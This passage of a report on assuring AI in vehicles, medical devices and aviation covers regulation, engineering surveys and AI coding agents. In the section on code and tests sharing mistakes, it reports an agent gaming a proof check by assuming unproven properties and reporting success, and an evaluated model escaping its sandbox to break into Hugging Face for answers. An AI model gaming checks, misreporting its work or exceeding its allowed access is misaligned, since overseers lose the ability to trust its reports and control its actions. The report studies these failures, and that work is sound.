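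Systems already on the market are mostly exempt until somebody changes their design significantly. Cooley notes that a company can keep selling new units of an old model. The exemption protects firms from redesigning finished products, but it could discourage a company from replacing an outdated model with a safer one, because the replacement would have to meet all the new requirements.

For most stand-alone systems, the provider will assess its own compliance and keep the documentation for the authorities, but an outside body will assess many AI medical devices. National market-surveillance authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), but they can't enforce Article 15 before its new dates.

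The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software that connect to a network or another device. It exempts cars, medical devices and certified aviation equipment, which have separate rules. Manufacturers must ensure that the products they sell have no known exploitable vulnerabilities, list the products' software components and normally provide security updates for at least five years. A walking robot with the same built-in encryption keys as every other unit would probably fail to meet these requirements.

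Manufacturers assess most products themselves, while some riskier categories need an outside assessor. Since 11 September 2026, the act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of its other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. Since 2023, applications for devices that contain software and can connect to the internet have had to include a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, evidence of secure development, and a list of software components. The FDA can refuse an application that leaves these out.

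The FDA also lets manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" for AI that will change. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, the maker of a program that finds tumours might plan to retrain it for a new scanner, and to release the new version only if it still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of scans. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

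| Rules | Who judges | When | Main evidence | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety law | The manufacturer, then NHTSA | Mostly after sale | Standards tests, then defects and crashes | In force |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | A national authority | Before sale, and for some updates | Audits, risk assessments and tests | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 | A national authority | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards | A safety case, tests and road data | Not yet in force |
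| EU AI Act, Article 15 | The provider or an outside body | Before sale | Technical documentation and tests | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Usually the manufacturer | Before sale and during support | Risk assessment and component list | Only partly applicable |
| FDA device rules | The FDA | Before sale, and for changes outside an accepted plan | An application with test results and plans | In force |

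### Approve first, or correct afterwards?

The best argument for correcting problems afterwards is that much of the evidence about rare faults doesn't exist until the cars are on the road, so an authority that required it before approval could never approve them. Delay could also hurt people. In the earlier invented example, human drivers have 20 serious crashes per 100 million miles and a driverless fleet has three. If a two-year approval process prevents the fleet from driving 400 million miles, and people drive those miles instead, the delay causes 68 extra serious crashes. This assumes that the fleet is safer, which is partly what the approval process is supposed to establish.

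The best argument for requiring approval before deployment is the risk of cyberattacks. Correcting problems after deployment works when they appear gradually, as they did with the school buses, when Waymo had weeks to notice a pattern. An intruder who controlled the update channel could make every car in the fleet dangerous at once, with no early incidents to learn from. An authority can check who holds the signing keys and whether remote assistants' accounts use two-factor authentication before the cars carry any passengers, because these checks don't require hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

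It therefore makes sense to approve what people can examine in advance and monitor the rest closely. Regulation 185 does roughly this on paper. US federal oversight is weakest on advance approval, because no outsider has to read a safety case before a driverless car carries passengers. Anyone who relies on correcting problems later also needs a quick way to stop a dangerous system. NHTSA opened its review of Waymo's school-bus repair almost a year after Waymo said the repair was complete, and the cars kept driving in the meantime.

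Neither model deals well with frequent updates. If an authority had approved Waymo's software in early 2025, that approval would have predated the fault introduced in August. Repeating the whole approval for every release would delay urgent security patches. The FDA's change plans offer a better compromise, and vehicle regulators could copy them. A plan for a robotaxi might let the company change its prediction software without seeking new approval, provided that each new version first waited correctly behind school buses in a few thousand simulations.

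## How far does engineering practice fall short, and why?

A change plan or safety case is reliable only if the engineering behind it is sound. Outsiders rarely see that engineering, so most of the evidence comes from engineers' own accounts in surveys and interviews. Engineers report some careful work, but also large gaps between what assurance requires and what teams do, especially in security testing and in checking third-party components.

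### Requirements and data records

Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues ran the survey that covers the most industries. They published it in 2025 but collected the answers between April and June 2019, before most of today's AI systems existed. Of the 129 people who started, 110 got past the opening questions, and many of the later questions drew only 30 to 40 answers. Space accounted for 40% of respondents, aviation for 16% and cars for 9%. About 45% put their software in aviation's two most severe categories, in which a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

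For 63% of the autonomous components, the written requirements were as detailed as those for other software, and for a quarter they were more detailed. This is less reassuring than it looks, because only 12% of the components used machine learning. Most of the others used methods such as explicit rules and planning algorithms, which are much easier to specify than a pedestrian detector.

For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, a study of learned perception in cars, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers, mostly from the Swedish car industry, for about an hour each between March and June 2025. They use "requirements debt" for requirements that are missing, unclear or out of date, and that someone will have to fix later. For example, a team may train its software to predict where pedestrians will walk without specifying how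 far ahead or how accurately it must predict, which leaves testers with nothing to test against. Or a team may install a new lidar with a different range, while the requirements for the software that combines the sensor data still describe the old one.

One machine-learning engineer said that a regression must be "justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". That is reasonable for average accuracy, but without a written minimum for each group of road users, a better average could hide a serious loss of accuracy for one group.

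Labelled data does part of the job of requirements, so the instructions given to labellers matter too. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organizations for *RE for AI in Practice* (2025). Carmakers and their suppliers typically kept labelling instructions under version control and improved them using feedback. But interviewees also described instructions that changed halfway through a project without the documents being updated, and uncertainty about whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Budget cuts had halved the rate of manual review in some work, and wrong labels got through. One interviewee said that fixing such errors cost three times as much as labelling the data properly at the start.

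A companion paper, *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), lists 18 recurring kinds of labelling error. One cause is that labellers often aren't told about their mistakes and so repeat them. The paper seems to use the same interviews, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Verification and security testing

Only 24% of the systems in the 2019 survey had gone through certification. Just over half of the respondents to another question had specifically verified the autonomous functions.

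Car companies now seem to test more systematically than that. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine testing experts from nine companies in six countries. Nearly all described testing in stages, from pure simulation through real hardware to whole vehicles. The experts had no agreed way to decide when a car was safe enough, and some relied partly on experience. Shortages of time and equipment sometimes made teams accept known limitations.

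Independent checking is less consistent. Interviewees for *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) described AI governance as internal and ad hoc, with standards that varied between teams. The study covers AI in general, so it may understate the amount of outside checking in aviation or medicine.

Security testing is the weakest area. When Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues asked which qualities people had verified and validated, 83% named performance, 56% safety and 11% security. Only 36 people answered, and four of them named security. Even if the 36 were a random sample, the true figure for security could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 26%, which would still be low.

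In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked 12 professionals about attacks on machine learning, such as poisoned training data. The researchers recruited them through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for alumni of the researchers' university. People with a security education or security work experience were more concerned about such attacks, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference.

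That contrast is weaker than it sounds. A p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong by chance if no link exists, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The p-values for security work experience and machine-learning work experience were nearly the same, at 0.035 and 0.056. The team also ran six such tests, and a common correction for multiple tests divides the threshold by six, to about 0.008. Neither security result is below that threshold.

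Larger studies that Kakkad and colleagues cite report similar findings. In one, which covered 28 organizations, most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. In another, with 72 participants, practitioners had little awareness of the threats because they prioritized functionality. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who test driving systems and lists defences against attacks among the testers' unmet needs, although 59% of respondents worked at research institutes.

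### Changes and incidents

Song, Nouri and colleagues worked with 21 practitioners at one carmaker for *From Research to Practice* (2026). The practitioners drew up 12 open questions about testing, and five people rated them from 1 to 5. Two questions about end-to-end driving systems, in which a single network turns sensor data into driving commands, scored highest, at 4.4 each. The question of how to reuse safety evidence when models and wireless updates change quickly scored 3.8.

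Saeeda and Abraham also heard that updates were outpacing revalidation. Some companies limit the risk by releasing software in stages. One of the nine experts in the study by Song, Gao and colleagues described release phases with mileage targets.

Companies can learn from incidents only if they can find out what happened. The same experts said that some critical failures occur too rarely to reproduce, and that others involve cars in distant regions, where engineers can't always get the complete logs. None of them had a general solution for failures that can't be reproduced.

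Developers who build on other people's models pay even less attention to what happens after release. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) analysed 16 interviews, 86 survey responses and 874 incidents from a public database. Of the common practices the survey covered, collecting users' feedback on failures was the least frequent, and about 13% of respondents never did it. Half the incidents involved unreliable output, such as self-driving cars running red lights. But only two of the 16 interviewees and 9% of the respondents worked on safety-critical systems, so these results mostly describe ordinary software teams.

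None of these samples is random. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face and interviewed 13 of them, and seven of the nine driving experts came through the researchers' existing contacts. People who volunteer to talk about testing may care about it more than their colleagues do, which would make practice look better than it is. But people who are asked about challenges will name some, even if their company works well. Interviews like these can show that a problem exists and how it arises, but not what share of companies have it, whether it is getting worse, or whether teams with better habits have fewer accidents.

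### Why the gap exists

The difficulty of writing a usable specification for a learned component may explain part of the shortfall. The interviews support this for perception, where the people writing labelling instructions kept finding new exceptions. That difficulty explains why requirements are incomplete, but not why teams change them without recording the change, since someone can still decide whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian and write it down.

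Saeeda and Abraham blame the shortfall mainly on speed rather than negligence, saying that models and sensors change faster than the documents that describe them. They are probably right, but companies choose how often to release software, so the outdated documents are partly the result of a business decision.

Some methods that engineers need don't exist yet or don't scale. Song, Nouri and colleagues searched for research on the carmaker's two most pressing questions and found 17 relevant papers among 1,389. Sixteen were about generating dangerous test scenarios, and only one dealt with how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete. Engineers who can't show that they have tested enough therefore have no known solution to apply. Weak security testing and missing version control don't have this excuse, because good tools for both have existed for years.

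A third explanation is that AI teams know data science but not safety. More than 80% of the developers surveyed by Gao and colleagues agreed that a lack of staff made failures harder to deal with, and one interviewee said his team had no AI safety specialist. But a shortage of safety training can't easily explain why only four of 36 respondents in the 2019 survey had checked security. That survey drew heavily on space and aviation, which have long safety traditions, and few of the components used machine learning. The old separation between safety and security engineering probably explains more of the result.

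The evidence for commercial pressure consists mostly of individual cases. Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities for the new flight-control software in the 737 MAX. The halved label reviews are a smaller example. Interviewees may find it easier to blame the budget than their own work, but the claim that repairs cost three times as much suggests that some of these savings were also poor financial decisions.

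Secrecy makes the gap hard to measure because it hides both good and bad practice. In the 2019 survey, 9% of respondents came from the car industry, compared with 33% in an earlier survey on a related subject by members of the same team. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues suspect that confidentiality rules kept people from answering. Secrecy also stops companies from learning from each other. One of the nine driving experts complained that developers rarely publish results that others can compare.

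The best-supported explanation is that suppliers pass on components without enough evidence, and buyers don't check them. Very different groups report it:

- In the 2019 survey, 19% of respondents had specifically verified the software and other material they reused, while 56% had not. A quarter reported bugs caused by reuse.
- Developers surveyed by Gao and colleagues rated poor documentation of models and datasets as one of their two biggest challenges. Half of the interviewees relied on the supplier to have prevented failures. One said that many people choose Meta's models because "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".
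- In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), which draws on 15 interviews, some firms couldn't assure their clients that their AI was secure because they had no such assurance from their own vendors.

A carmaker can require test results in its supplier contracts, but a small company that downloads a free model has nobody to ask for them.

### Differences between industries

Aviation is strongest in written requirements, independent checks and change control. It also has a good system for learning from near misses. Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to report them confidentially to NASA since 1976. But aviation has achieved its safety record mostly with conventional code, so the record doesn't show how well the industry would manage a learned component if it relied on one as heavily as robotaxis do.

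Car companies have more experience with learned components. The better ones test in stages, keep versions of their labelling instructions and release updates gradually. Unlike most software companies, car companies also have to report certain crashes and safety defects in the United States. Their weak points are deciding when a car is safe enough and keeping requirements up to date.

These surveys offer little evidence about what engineers do in medicine and robotics. Makers of connected medical devices must at least have the security records that the US regulator requires. Practice in robotics varies so widely that an average would mean very little. Builders of spacecraft often test them exhaustively, while some Unitree walking robots all shared the same built-in encryption keys.

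### The case against heavier assurance

Some developers think, with some justification, that the old process rules measure paperwork instead of safety. One developer told Gao and colleagues that disclaimers in the documentation were a way to avoid responsibility for failures. Kroll and colleagues also worry that paperwork can become a ritual. None of the surveys shows that teams with more documents have safer products.

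But the records the interviewees missed most were practical ones, because labellers need to know what to label and testers need to know what counts as a failure. Kroll and colleagues want safety staff in senior positions, honest reviews after near misses, and rewards for people who habitually look for problems, and they don't recommend paying less attention to process.

Developers also argue that fast updates and fleet monitoring fix faults sooner than long reviews would. Repairs can be fast, as when Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars for the school-bus fault in under two weeks. But the evidence doesn't support relying on monitoring alone. A fast update had introduced that fault, and cars drove into closed freeway lanes again after two rounds of repairs. Monitoring also works only for failures that somebody can see, such as a car passing a school bus, which leaves a record. A program that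 misses a tumour may leave no sign of the error for months.

The most serious objection is that delaying a safer system leads to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Starting earlier saved more lives in most of their scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. This result depends on the cars being safer when they are introduced and continuing to improve. Waymo's crash record makes it fairly plausible that its cars are safer on city streets, but it doesn't make the same claim plausible for every company that wants to start.

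Even then, the argument is much stronger against keeping cars off the road than against checking updates, because a fleet that waits for an update keeps driving on the old version. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and has three serious crashes per 100 million miles, and a new release would cut that to 2.7. Holding the release back for a week of extra checks would lead to 0.012 additional serious crashes on average, or one for every 83 such delays. If the company instead parked the fleet for that week and human drivers with 20 serious crashes per 100 million miles drove the same distance, there would be 0.68 more serious crashes on average than with the old version, which is more than 50 times the increase from delaying the release.

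The extra week of checks can also prevent crashes. Suppose a release has a hidden fault that adds one serious crash per 100 million miles, and the company needs nine weeks to find and fix it. The fleet drives 36 million miles in that time, so the fault causes 0.36 serious crashes on average. That is 30 times the harm from the delay, so the extra week is worthwhile if the checks catch such a fault in more than one release in 30.

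## Does AI that writes and checks code make these systems safer?

Engineers often skip security tests or let requirements go out of date because they lack time, and AI can now do much of this testing and updating. But AI also produces a lot of new code that somebody has to check.

AI writes most of the new code at the leading AI companies. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's figure of 75% and a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used coding agents at work every day. A coding agent is a language model that can read a project's files, edit them and run tests.

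### Use in safety-critical products

Car companies are trying coding agents too. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial at AUMOVIO, a car-parts supplier, in which nine developers used an AI assistant on production software. The assistant could write code, edit it, or check it against rules for safe programming. The developers could run the check at any time, including on code they had written themselves. They rated the assistant fairly highly, but only one of the nine said its output always followed the rules.

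The researchers also compared AI-written code with AUMOVIO's own code for 822 functions. In C, the human code broke 2.45 coding rules per function, more than the code from any of the AI models. But the automatic checker favored code that retested every input, even when another part of the program had already tested it. Human programmers often left out these repeated tests, which take up memory and make timing harder to predict. In C++, where the rules were more about program structure, the human code broke the fewest rules. Newer models have overtaken the ones in this comparison, but the checker's results would be misleading for them in the same way.

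The main safety standards allow companies to use AI-written code, but not to trust it unchecked. In aviation, if a tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output, DO-178C requires the team to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough. ISO 26262 requires car companies to assess whether a tool's mistakes could make the car unsafe and how likely the team is to notice them. A company can therefore use an unqualified AI to write brake software if its usual reviews and tests cover all the code. If the AI also replaced the reviewers, the company would have to qualify it, which would be very hard for a model that its supplier can update without notice.

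### How secure is AI-written code?

Sun and colleagues ran the most recent controlled test. They took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where programmers had once made a dangerous memory mistake, removed the code, and asked five agents to write it again. In one version of each task, similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check, and in the other it didn't. Each agent tried each version five times.

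The agents did much worse when the surrounding code contained bad examples. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that compiled and resisted the known attack in 91% of its attempts with good examples nearby, but in only 42% with bad ones. Across the five agents, the average drop was 35 percentage points and the smallest was 25. Warning the agents not to copy bugs, or reminding them about security, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The newest models in the test were GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026.

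The agents could often find the flaw in their own code when the researchers told them to review it. In a sample of the vulnerable code, GPT-6 Astra identified the flaw 76% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 64% of the time. Without a request to review, GPT-6 Astra never mentioned the flaw in its final message, and Opus 5.5 mentioned it in only 12% of cases. A separate review step therefore seems well worth adding. However, the researchers requested reviews only of code they knew was vulnerable, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms such a step would raise.

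This copying is a particular problem for companies with a lot of old code. Human developers had already spread one unsafe use of pickle across six inference servers, and agents can copy much faster. According to Krentsel and colleagues, agents also sometimes request software packages that don't exist, and attackers register those names in advance.

These results don't give an overall defect rate for AI-written code, because Sun and colleagues chose places where mistakes are easy to make. The results also don't show that people would do better. The original programmers got all 20 places wrong, but the places were included in the test because of those mistakes.

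The available comparison with human programmers comes from everyday projects, where people and agents weren't doing the same tasks. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports that code written almost entirely by agents introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code written by people alone, and 3.2 times the rate of code that people and agents wrote together. The rate for shared code was therefore only about 1.2 times the human rate. Human attention may have made most of the difference, or developers may have taken more care where security mattered. The agents in that study are out of date. An automatic scanner counted the vulnerabilities, so the figures may have some of the same problems as AUMOVIO's.

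### When the code and the tests share a mistake

For a safety case, the most worrying mistakes are those an AI makes in both the code and the tests. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents write security software and prove properties of it. One program used SSH, a method of logging in securely to another computer. The agent swapped two values in the formula for the encryption keys, but every proof succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the values. The connection appeared to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed because the program at the other end was OpenSSH, which other people had written. If the agent had written both programs, they would have calculated the same wrong key and the test would have passed.

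The same thing could happen in a car. An agent could make the timestamp mistake described earlier in the perception software, then write a test that expected the time of sending instead of the time the picture was taken. The test would pass, and the car would still brake 3 metres too late.

Suppose an AI misunderstands 10 in every 1,000 requirements, and independent tests catch 90% of the resulting mistakes, leaving one. If the same AI writes the tests and repeats half of its misunderstandings in them, the tests miss all five of those mistakes and a tenth of the other five, leaving an average of 5.5 mistakes per 1,000 requirements.

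Using a different AI for the tests probably helps, but less than one might hope. Krentsel and colleagues point out that reviewers who work from the same incomplete documents can overlook the same omissions. Tests are more independent if they come from outside the project. Philipp used test values published with encryption standards and found a program that worked only for the smallest key size. A car company can similarly use measurements from a real car.

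An agent may also pass a check without doing the work. When Philipp's agent couldn't prove some properties of its encryption code, it told the proof tool to assume they were true and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded parts of the code from the proof instead. Krentsel and colleagues describe a more extreme case from a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers.

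### AI that finds flaws

AI is also very good at finding bugs in other people's code. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, fixed two critical flaws that AI had found. The flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI said that AI found them before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

The defenders' lead was short. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out. OpenAI's account could still be true, because information can leak after a flaw is found and before it is fixed, and an attacker's AI can find the same flaw independently. Some operators spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP at all. A plant with a web-based control panel could easily have the same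 problem.

AI probably helps defenders more with new products and attackers more with old ones. A company can run an AI audit on a new robot before selling it, with full access to the source code, while attackers have to wait for the release. Attackers have the advantage with a plant controller that has been in service for 20 years, because they can exploit a newly found flaw immediately, while the owner may need weeks to test a patch.

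### Proofs of working software

AI has greatly reduced the human work needed for proofs about ordinary software. The 7,500 lines of the seL4 kernel took about 25 person-years to verify. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, including some from the encryption library that Windows uses. AI agents wrote about 125,000 lines of proof, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

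Ho and colleagues estimate the cost with AI at a few dollars per line of code. At $3 a line, 16,700 lines would cost about $50,000, far less than the 25 years of salaries for seL4. This comparison overstates the savings, because the seL4 figure includes designing the kernel and developing new tools, while the $50,000 leaves out the experts who built the verification tools and reviewed the specifications. Still, verification is getting much faster. One part of an encryption algorithm initially took the team about six months to verify. An agent can now specify, write and verify a whole additional algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review.

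The proofs also exposed bugs. In existing code for an encryption method called FrodoKEM, a function that compares two lists of numbers should return either "equal" or "different". A programmer had shifted a value by 8 binary places instead of 16, so some unequal lists produced neither answer, which could leak information about a secret. Other methods can catch such mistakes too, since ordinary testing and an outside audit independently found two of the project's other bugs.

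Other projects report similar savings:

- Philipp's agents needed about six hours of supervision for a program that took a junior developer about six weeks. Philipp puts the saving at 20 to 40 times, based on this one comparison. For much of the software, the agents proved only that certain errors, such as number overflows, can't happen while it runs.
- Lean (2026) describes a proof about a safety check in Move, a language for financial contracts. It took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five or six months without AI.
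- In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), agents proved every theorem in a set of programming problems, at a median cost of about a dollar each. The specifications came with the problems, which is rarely true of a new product.
- Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, had AI write the specifications as well as the proofs for three existing programs. It produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

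The autopilot is the most relevant of these to AI safety in vehicles. Encryption is an unusually easy case, because a published standard defines exactly what the program must calculate. No such standard exists for a car's planning software, and none of this work shows how to prove that a neural network recognizes pedestrians. Proofs that take little effort to produce should be most useful for the small pieces of conventional code that protect the rest of the system, such as a runtime monitor or the program that checks the signatures on updates.

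The tools behind the proofs also need checking. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had agents build verified programs to check the answers of other proof tools. This exposed defects in five automatic solvers and three proof checkers, including defects that could make a tool accept a false claim. The new programs needed checking too, because in one test a deliberately damaged version passed its own verification and then printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof. A kirancodes.me blog post, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes a related problem. Damaged inputs to a verified version of the compression program zlib exposed a memory flaw in the supporting software that Lean supplies to run it.

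### Does the hard work move to people?

If code and proofs become easy to produce, other work will limit how quickly systems are developed. Krentsel and colleagues expect two bottlenecks: people with the authority to decide what a system should do have to judge its requirements (the requirement gap), and somebody has to test the system in realistic conditions (the model gap).

An AI might write ten versions of a car's braking software in a day and prove that each meets its specification. The company would still need to test the car on a track and in bad weather, probably for several weeks, to find out how it actually brakes. It would also have to decide whether missing 7% of pedestrians is acceptable, which can't be settled by a proof.

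Some researchers want AI to take over much of this work as well. Mavridou and colleagues propose that a language model translate each requirement from ordinary English into several precise versions, one for each possible reading. Software then shows an engineer situations in which the versions differ. For example, a car may be required to stop for a school bus with flashing lights. This could mean that the car may stop briefly and then drive on, or that it must wait until the lights go off. An engineer who saw both versions could quickly reject the dangerous one.

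Mavridou and colleagues also propose using models that process both images and text to check which conditions a set of test images covers, and to monitor a car's perception while it drives. This proposal is less convincing because they give a worked example but no evidence of how often such a monitor would be right, and they acknowledge that these models struggle with complex spatial relationships. The monitor would also be a large neural network, so it might miss the same people as the detector.

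AI will probably take over most of the search for missing requirements. A model that has learned from thousands of accident reports could easily ask whether "pedestrian" includes people in wheelchairs, and could keep asking such questions without tiring. Agents seldom ask questions now; *SWE-chat* found that they stopped to ask for clarification in only 3% of turns. That should be fairly easy to improve, and Krentsel and colleagues also want agents to look for ambiguities and raise them with people.

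Both groups leave the final choice to a person. An AI could suggest an acceptable number of missed pedestrians, perhaps with better reasons than a tired committee would give, but the company is still responsible for the people its cars might hit, so someone there has to approve the number.

Real-world testing will be harder to hand over to AI. AI can choose better test cases, build more accurate simulators and detect when a simulator's predictions are wrong. But it can't learn how a worn brake behaves on an icy road from a simulator if the designers never measured that behavior.
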